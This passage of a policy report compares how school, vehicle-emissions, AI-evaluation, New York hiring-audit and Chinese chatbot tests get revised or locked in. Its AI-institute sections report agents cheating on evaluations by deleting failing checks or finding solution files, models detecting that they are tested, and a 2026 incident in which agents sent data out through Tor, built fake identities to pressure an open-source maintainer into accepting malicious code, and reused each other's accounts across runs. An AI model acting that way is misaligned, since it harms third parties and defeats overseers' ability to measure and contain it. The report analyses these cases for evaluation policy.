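| 2016 | Old | About 37% | – |
| 2018 | New | About 8% | – |
| 2021 | New | 11–12% | 18% |
| 2023 | New | 11–12% | 19% |

The size of the gap depends on the data. ICCT's 2017 edition put it at 42 per cent for 2016, and ICCT (2024) put it at 14 per cent for 2022, a little above the newer estimate. But every edition shows a steep rise under the old test. A separate review, *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, also found a gap of 30 to 40 per cent that was still growing.

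This was the kind of score inflation that Koretz found in school tests. Wheels Within Wales' *Mileage gap widens between test and true figures* reports that after 2012 emissions fell by nearly 11 per cent in the laboratory but only 2 per cent on the road.

The new test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure, is longer and runs at higher speeds. It applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later, with a short exemption for leftover stock. It greatly narrowed the gap between official and real-world emissions, but the gap soon began to widen again. The gap is largest for plug-in hybrids, because their official values are calculated as if owners drove on electricity far more than they do. In 2023 these cars emitted about five times their official value.

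As a result, the official figures still exaggerate progress. Official emissions from new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15 per cent. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and real emissions by an estimated 1 per cent.

### What the Volkswagen scandal contributed

Europe's new vehicle test procedure was already well advanced before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT published papers on it in 2013 and 2014, and a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted it in March 2014. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised laboratory tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Europe updated its test after this scandal, as the common account says (Clean Energy Wire, 2024).

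The scandal also concerned a different failure, because Volkswagen's software hid nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs, while the growing gap was in carbon dioxide emissions and fuel consumption. Manufacturers could lower their official figures for these without illegal software, by designing cars for an undemanding cycle and choosing favourable test conditions that the rules allowed. A new cycle would not have stopped Volkswagen either, since software that recognises one schedule of speeds can be written to recognise another. Measurements on the road exposed the cheating. The scandal probably made the new test harder to delay, but work on it had already begun.

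### Translating the old targets

The EU's target for 2020 was an average of 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on the old test. The new test gave higher readings for the same car, so applying the same number to it would have tightened the target overnight. Until the end of 2020, officials therefore used a computer model to estimate what each newly tested car would have scored on the old test. From 2021 each manufacturer got a target in the new units:

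$$\text{new target} = \text{new-test average in 2020} \times \frac{\text{old-test target}}{\text{old-test average in 2020}}$$

This is a simple form of linking, based on cars that had a score on both tests. Its weakness was that manufacturers supplied the scores. Suppose a company's cars averaged 95 on the old test, exactly meeting its target, and 115 on the new one. Its new target would be 115. If it reported 120, its target would be 120, and it could meet that without improving its cars.

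The EU had also planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from the 2021 level, so an inflated starting point would have weakened those targets too. With a cut of 15 per cent, the company in the example would have to reach 102 instead of 97.75.

In 2018 the European Commission found signs that manufacturers were doing this. Some declared higher emissions than the tests had measured, and some ran the tests with a flat battery or with the system that stops the engine at traffic lights switched off. The EU then required manufacturers to report the measured values and based the 2021 targets on those. Manufacturers that had tried for years to get low scores wanted high ones for this purpose. A regulator that links two tests can expect AI developers to distort their results in a similar way if those results set the new threshold.

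### Why Europe could replace its test

The biggest difference is that Congress put the 1975 procedures into a statute, which only Congress can amend, whereas the European Commission could introduce the new procedure through a regulation of its own, with the approval of a committee of national officials. The EU's 2007 law on vehicle emissions told the Commission to adapt the test cycles if they stopped reflecting real driving. The new test still took another ten years, and the gap between test results and real driving grew for most of that time.

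Independent measurements mattered in both the US and Europe but led to different results. In the US, several studies showed that the label was too optimistic, and EPA corrected it. That probably reduced the pressure to change the compliance test, because buyers now had a realistic figure. In Europe, drivers, tax offices and climate officials all relied on the same official value, so its inaccuracy affected all of them.

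Europe now makes such measurements routinely. According to the European Environment Agency, new cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and the law requires the Commission to use their data to check that the official values remain representative. The Commission also had until 2026 to assess whether, from 2030, it could adjust each manufacturer's results if the gap between laboratory and road grew. Díaz and colleagues think the data would allow this as early as 2027. With this adjustment, a manufacturer would gain little from doing better in the laboratory than on the road, even if the EU kept the same test.

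## How AI safety institutes test models, and how soon the tests date

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. Their tests, unlike those for schools and cars, are voluntary for companies, and no permit depends on the result. The institutes' record of changing their tests therefore gives some idea of how often testers would change an AI test if they didn't have to amend a statute or go through rulemaking.

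### Access by agreement

The United Kingdom founded its AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Much of its work is testing new models before release. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers sometimes let the institute switch off a model's safety filters to see what the model could do without them.

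The British institute cannot compel companies to give it access to their models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the White House asked the leading AI companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, but they conclude that it can no longer take access for granted.

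The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Companies cooperate with the centre voluntarily too. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House began to rethink its hands-off policy after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to be released publicly. The centre took on new voluntary evaluations, and the administration considered mandatory reviews of all new models. It was unclear what testing standards the centre would use.

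In June 2026 the White House told the centre to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations, citing national security, as Mahasenan (2026) reported in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. A classified benchmarking process began the same month, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

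The centre still publishes some assessments and guidance. In July 2026 a joint assessment with the British institute found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre's draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people, opened for public comment on 24 November.

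An international network links the two institutes with others. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

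| | UK institute | US centre | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Tests models and develops methods | Tests models and writes guidance | Agrees on methods |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Through its members |
| Published in 2026 | Results for named models, software, methods | Guidance, but few evaluation results after June | A guide to automated tests |

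### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the quickest kind of test to run, especially if they are multiple-choice. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who worked on such tests at the British institute, explain that open questions reveal more about a model, but good ones are hard to write, and correct answers can be worded in many ways. Testers now often have a second language model mark the answers, using a scheme that experts wrote.

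For agent tasks, the British institute uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to take many steps to reach a goal, such as a protected piece of data. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, rates its agent tasks by how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, though someone who already knew the project might be faster.

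An uplift trial measures how much a model helps a person. Suppose 50 volunteers attempt a laboratory task with an AI model and the internet, and another 50 attempt it with the internet alone. If 30 succeed in the first group and 20 in the second, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 39. A larger trial would be more precise but take longer and cost more, and a newer model might be released before it ended.

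In safeguard tests, testers pose as malicious users and try to get past the filters and training that developers use to keep a model from giving harmful help. These tests become outdated when attackers improve, even if the model stays the same. In February 2026 the British institute published an automated technique for generating "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. These are attacks that work on many different requests. Any safeguard test from before that month would have missed the technique.

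### The network's guide of July 2026

The first best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only existing tests that a program or another model can mark. It leaves out safeguard tests, uplift trials and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agent tasks. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's members will work on agents next.

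The limited scope is understandable for a first agreement among ten governments, but it means the most settled international advice concerns the tests that are easiest to standardise. The guide itself warns that automating marking can push testers towards whatever a machine can score, even if they wanted to measure something else.

The guide recommends that testers first try different prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the questions, and then use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the settings to the questions that produce the final score. Splitting the benchmark makes that score less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions leaves 40 to 60 for the final score, and with 50 questions, a model that gets half of all such questions right would typically score about 7 percentage points too high or too low by chance.

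The guide also recommends that testers keep full logs and number each version of a test, so that readers know which one produced a result. Testers should mark all models by the same criteria. The guide is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may fail to show what another can do. This is a weaker kind of comparability than in the American school waivers, because it applies to different models on one test and does not require a new test to agree with an old one.

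### How soon tests become too easy

METR's task sets provide the best record of how soon AI tests become saturated. METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. By late 2025, METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original results took people eight hours or less, and the best models could already do many of them, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR released an expanded set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described that set as already "nearly saturated".

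Changing the tasks also changed the scores of old models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Such revisions are tolerable in research, but if a law had set a limit of three hours, a 55 per cent increase would have put a model previously rated at two hours over the limit, even though the model itself had not changed.

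In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Scores were also rising on tasks that are hard to mark.

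Long tasks are expensive to time. For a 27-hour task, METR has to pay a professional for most of a working week per attempt, and it needs more than one attempt to get a reliable figure. Comparing models with people also becomes less useful once the models outperform them.

The doubling time gives a rough estimate of how long a test will last. If a test's longest tasks are $h$ times as long as the best model's present time horizon, the horizon reaches them after about

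$$3.6 \times \log_2 h \text{ months}$$

A test with tasks four times as long as the current horizon would last about seven months. To last through a two-year review cycle, a test would need tasks about 100 times as long as the current horizon. If that horizon is 27 hours, each task would take 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The estimate assumes that the trend continues, and it applies mainly to software. Tests of other abilities may last longer.

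The British institute has seen similar progress in its narrower set of cyber tasks. The length of the tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, the doubling time had shortened, and recent models exceeded the trend. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

A test's settings can also become outdated. Testers usually limit how much computing an agent may use on each task. When the institute raised that limit, agents solved harder tasks, and the most advanced models appeared to improve at a different rate. A required test with a fixed limit could therefore understate what newer models can do, even if its tasks were still hard enough.

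### Leaked answers and cheating

A test also becomes less useful once its questions leak. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of a 1,000-question benchmark unaided, but 200 of the answers were in its training data. It will get those 200 right and 60 per cent of the other 800, for a score of 68 per cent. A better model that can answer 65 per cent and has not seen any of the answers would rank below it.

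The network recommends keeping test questions or answers private. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that testers should report enough for others to understand and trust their results, except for material such as cyber datasets, which could help attackers or leak into training data. Secrecy would be harder to maintain if the law required the tests, because a company that fails will want to see the questions and dispute the marking.

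Agents can also cheat during a test. The network warns that a model may search for answers online, delete a check that its code fails, or find a solution file left on the test machine. In July 2026 the British institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can scan the logs for cheating, or prevent some of it by cutting off internet access. But real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with the model.

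### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the laboratory test, but a language model may detect a test without being designed to, because the task looks artificial.

Models can sometimes learn a great deal about their testers. In April 2026 the British institute described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox meant to isolate it from other systems. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

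Testers have no reliable way to correct for this awareness. They can report when a model writes that it may be in a test, but a model may notice without writing so. The network's guide treats measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem. The problem is greatest for tests of how a model tends to behave. A model that suspects it is being tested may still try its best on a chemistry question, but if it resists a staged temptation to misbehave, that is only weak evidence that it would do the same outside a test.

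Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulated one. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous cyber capabilities, found that agents had taken real actions online during its evaluations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the models mostly believed they were in a simulation.

### The British cyber test of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute noticed data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent in a routine cyber evaluation was sending the data. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour and described its findings in its *Incident Report* (2026).

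To compare an existing cyber range with a new one, the institute tested seven models on the two ranges in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were common in the field.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Agents also cooperated across separate runs. One left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

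The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and nine with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had 43 runs in total, so about a fifth of them included unsanctioned actions. This is not an estimate of how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary use, because the public versions have their filters on and the test was faulty. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. But the agent also exceeded those limits in some runs where it had everything it needed.

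The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor each run in progress, and reassess how it designs its tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery, it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. By then it had also published a new evaluation of the same kind of attack in simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

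The institute later replayed the original scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate may therefore reflect better behaviour, greater evaluation awareness or both.

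The institute stopped a dangerous test the same day and changed the design without asking anyone's permission. If a regulation had prescribed this test, including the open internet access, the regulator would have had to suspend or amend the rule. If permission to release a model had depended on the result, a nine-week pause would also have forced a choice between holding back new models and releasing them untested.

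The incident is also evidence that old methods can persist even when no law requires them. The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The old setting stayed in place because nobody had reviewed it in time. No rule or high switching cost kept it there, so this was not lock-in.

### How voluntary methods could harden

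Shared software can make a voluntary method hard to leave. The British institute released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, as open source in April 2024, and several other national institutes and independent testers now use it. In June 2026 the institute published an Engineering Playbook and more of its testing software as a model for other organisations building their own platforms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the industry standard. They argue that this would lower costs for new testing firms and let British firms hire people already trained on it.

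Inspect becomes more appealing with every new user, an example of Arthur's increasing returns. But it is a tool for running tests, so its users can replace one benchmark with another. The network's guide recommends building evaluations from interchangeable parts and describes such software as well suited to this. A common program could therefore make tests easier to change, as long as the new test runs on it. It might put very different methods, such as uplift trials with human volunteers, at a disadvantage.

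The benchmarks that come with the software are a more likely source of lock-in. Inspect and Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, include many public benchmarks that a new testing firm can easily run. The network also advises testers to consider whether others have already published results on a benchmark, because those results help testers check and interpret new scores. This advice is sensible for each tester, but it favours benchmarks that are already popular.

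Common reporting formats are less likely to lock in particular tests, because a regulator could require the reports and still let testers change the tests. METR has contributed to two such formats. STREAM covers what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and for now it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside testers. Lock-in would become a problem if companies had to report their score on one named benchmark, because they would have to keep running it.

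Contracts could tie testers more firmly to existing tests. The British institute has paid outsiders for new tests, for instance through a bounty programme it announced in November 2024. A firm that builds a benchmark for a government has a commercial interest in keeping that benchmark in use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and want the UK's national accreditation body to certify firms that meet them. If certification required particular methods, firms that had paid to learn those methods would have a reason to oppose changing them. Certifying firms for general competence would reduce this risk.

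The most direct route to lock-in is through formal standards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said that it wanted to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Its methods could still become binding if a standards body adopted them and a law then cited the standard.

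American guidance could follow a similar path. The network based much of its guide on an earlier NIST document, AI 800-2, so one agency's advice has already spread to a group of ten members. In October 2026, after the summer's incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity and checking containment before restarting an agent. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. A statute that copied those details, rather than only the ten headings, would leave no room for such changes.

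### What the freedom to revise costs

The institutes and METR have revised their tests much faster than the school and vehicle regulators did. In 2026 METR changed its task set at least once and had to design even longer tasks. The same year, the British institute tried out a new cyber range, reconsidered its computing limits and rebuilt its security. None of these changes required a vote or a public comment period.

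The lack of legal consequences is probably only part of the reason for this speed. The testers also had a strong practical reason to change, because they learn almost nothing about the next model from a saturated test, whereas a 1975 driving cycle still distinguishes fuel-efficient cars from inefficient ones. American states also often replaced their school tests, even under a federal mandate. The comparison is better evidence of how legal consequences affect particular steps. The British institute could withdraw a test within hours and change its design within weeks because no company's right to sell a model depended on the result.

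That freedom has a drawback, because companies and governments have it too. A developer that dislikes a new test can refuse to submit its next model, and an institute that wants to keep its access may hesitate to design tests that embarrass its partners. During the 17 days in autumn 2026, the British institute had up-to-date methods but could not count on having new models to test. In the United States, the White House could stop the centre from publishing evaluation reports by telling it to stop. Because the centre has no duty to publish, it can also drop a useful practice as easily as an outdated one.

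A statute could solve some of these problems by requiring developers to give an institute access to their models and requiring the institute to publish what it safely can, while leaving the choice of methods to the testers. The British institute would then no longer depend on the companies' goodwill for access, and it could still have withdrawn its cyber test on 28 July. This arrangement would be harder to maintain if the law also made a model's release depend on the result, because developers would want to know in advance which test they had to pass.

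## Two early AI rules that specify the test: New York City and China

New York City and China both wrote an AI test into their rules instead of letting testers choose the method. New York prescribes a ratio that auditors must calculate for automated hiring tools, while China prescribes question banks and pass rates for chatbots and other generative AI services. New York began to enforce its law in July 2023, and a Chinese standards committee published the first draft of its test that October.

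### New York's annual bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to hiring and promotion software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties start at 500 dollars for a first violation and rise after that, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

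The statute requires the audit to include an analysis of disparate impact. A hiring procedure has a disparate impact if it applies the same criteria to everyone but lets through a smaller share of one group than of another. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets the formula for measuring this in its rules, which it can amend without a City Council vote.

The rules leave much else to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

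### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, meaning the share of the group's candidates whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio then compares each group with the most successful one:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 40 per cent and 30 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

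New York's rule sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might use the figure as evidence in a discrimination case under another law.

Some tools give every candidate a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the department first proposed comparing the groups' average scores. After a second round of rulemaking, to which the research institute Data & Society submitted its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the department chose instead to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because both miss differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores.

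For example, suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, who are 16 men and 4 women, the selection rates are 16 and 4 per cent, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

### The federal four-fifths guideline

The ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted jointly in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.75 in the first example is below that threshold.

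A low ratio does not by itself break federal law, but the employer then has to validate the procedure by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, as the National Law Review explains. A lifting test for warehouse workers might have a ratio of 0.5 and still be lawful if it predicts who can do the work. New York City adopted the ratio but not the 0.8 threshold or the validation step. Its audit therefore gives the public a ratio but no evidence of whether the tool picks good workers.

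The guidelines lost much of their federal support in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. According to Mondaq, the office also found that the guidelines' validation requirements "radically deviate" from what the statute requires, and that common selection procedures should be presumed lawful. The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

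The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked for the opinion and plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC says the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact without them, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses.

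None of this changes New York's formula, because the city's rules define the ratio themselves. The city may soon require a calculation that the EEOC has abandoned. But that would be weak evidence of lock-in, because the Justice Department objected to holding employers liable for disparate impact in the way the EEOC had done, and did not propose a better way to measure it. A more accurate test would not settle this dispute, which is about what the law should measure.

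### How many employers comply

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits in the first six months after the law took effect. The number is hard to interpret because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they searched employers' websites for audits. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

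New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". He also criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

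According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

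The published audits are also unlikely to be typical. An employer whose tool gets a poor ratio can stop using it, or decide that the law does not apply, and then has nothing to publish. So even a complete collection of published ratios would be a poor guide to how biased hiring tools are in general.

### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that picked candidates by lottery would get a ratio close to 1, the best possible result, for every large group, but it would be useless for finding good workers. The ratio also depends on who applies. If an employer advertises more widely and attracts many women with little experience, the women's ratio may fall even though the tool has not changed.

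With few candidates, chance has a large effect on the ratio. If a tool selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the women's ratio is 0.75. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. The 1978 guidelines warned against relying on differences that come from small numbers and are not statistically significant, but New York City does not require a significance test.

The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, although a tool could easily put older or disabled candidates at a disadvantage. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) examined audits done under the law and built software to produce them. The problems they list with the law include the range of groups covered, the impact ratio itself and the reliability of the data.

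### Is New York's audit locked in?

Better methods are available. Filippi and colleagues want a measure that covers the whole distribution of scores. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out a broader audit that examines the company's governance and assesses risk as well as analyzing disparate impact. Auditors can already use both, because the law sets only a minimum. Their reports would still include the old measure alongside the better one, with little extra burden.

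The signs of lock-in are mostly missing. The department has revised the formula at least once, replacing the average with the median before it began to enforce the law. Another change now would disrupt little, because there are few published audits and no pass mark to convert. There is no record of officials conceding the ratio's faults but keeping it because a change would be too expensive, and the Comptroller's criticism concerned enforcement.

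Employers still have reasons to prefer the present test, because it is simple and nobody can fail it. Audit firms that have built software around it also have reasons to keep it, but they sell other services too, and a broader audit would bring them more work. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, a company in this market, and Galdon Clavell founded the audit firm Eticas, so some of the ratio's best-informed critics stand to gain from replacing it. After only three years of weak enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the ratio will be hard to change once more employers comply.

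### How China's filing system works

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued in July 2023, apply to far more than hiring. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through an official procedure that starts at the local office of the internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. A company that offers its own model files with the national regulator, while one that builds an application on a model already on file only has to register locally.

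By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. The lists contain only services that succeeded, so they do not show how many failed the test.

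The Interim Measures call for a security assessment but do not specify the questions or the pass rates. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set these in a technical document issued in February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The document instructs providers to submit an assessment based on it when they file. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment that the Interim Measures require.

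A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies are formally free to ignore. But its stated purpose is to support filing, registration and testing, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to follow it.

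### The questions and the pass rates

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, concern "socialist core values". Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

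The provider builds three banks of questions and tests the model on a random sample from each:

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that might produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

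The bank of 2,000 must contain at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The provider should update all three banks at least once a month. It should also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update it every week, and check samples of its training data.

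A model that refused every question would meet the first limit on refusals but fail the second, which allows at most 15 refusals in 300 questions. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider cannot pass by blocking every political subject.

The 90 per cent limit is less strict than it looks because it is an average over all the risks, with no separate pass mark for each. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one risk, a model that fails all of them loses only 2.5 percentage points. Rare faults can also go undetected in small categories. If a model defames someone in 1 per cent of its answers to defamation questions, it has an 82 per cent chance of answering 20 of them without a fault.

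The result also depends on how hard the provider makes the questions. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 99 per cent of plain questions but only 70 per cent of disguised ones. If 30 per cent of the questions are disguised, it scores 90.3 per cent and would normally pass, but if half are disguised, it scores 84.5 per cent and fails.

The 2025 standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but the standard does not require providers to keep those questions out of the final test. Reusing them would inflate the score, as coaching inflated test scores in schools.

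### What changed between the versions

The test went through four published versions in about eighteen months. The first was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The technical document followed in February 2024. In May, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China published a draft of the national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024).

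| | Draft, October 2023 | Technical document, February 2024 | Draft standard, May 2024 | National standard, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Main bank of 2,000 questions | Required | Recommended | In an appendix "for reference" | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Pass rate of 90% | Required | Required | In the appendix | Required |
| Refusal limits of 95% and 5% | Required | Required | In the appendix | In the appendix |
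| New questions | No fixed interval | Monthly, recommended | Monthly, in the appendix | Monthly, in the appendix |
| Coverage beyond the 31 risks | None | None | Text, images, audio and video | The same, and every language the service supports |
| Checks of the answers | By hand, by keyword and by classification model | The same | The same | By hand and by software |
| Proof that another method works equally well | Provider may submit it | Provider may submit it | No such clause | No such clause |

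The drafters kept all the main numbers, but most lost legal force when moved to the appendix. None of the four texts gives a reason for choosing 2,000 questions or 90 per cent. Duties to update appeared only in the second version, and they are the most useful change for keeping the test current.

The drafters did remove other numbers. The technical document instructed providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each provider set its own limit. The drafters also dropped a rule that a service built on another company's model must use one already on file with the regulator.

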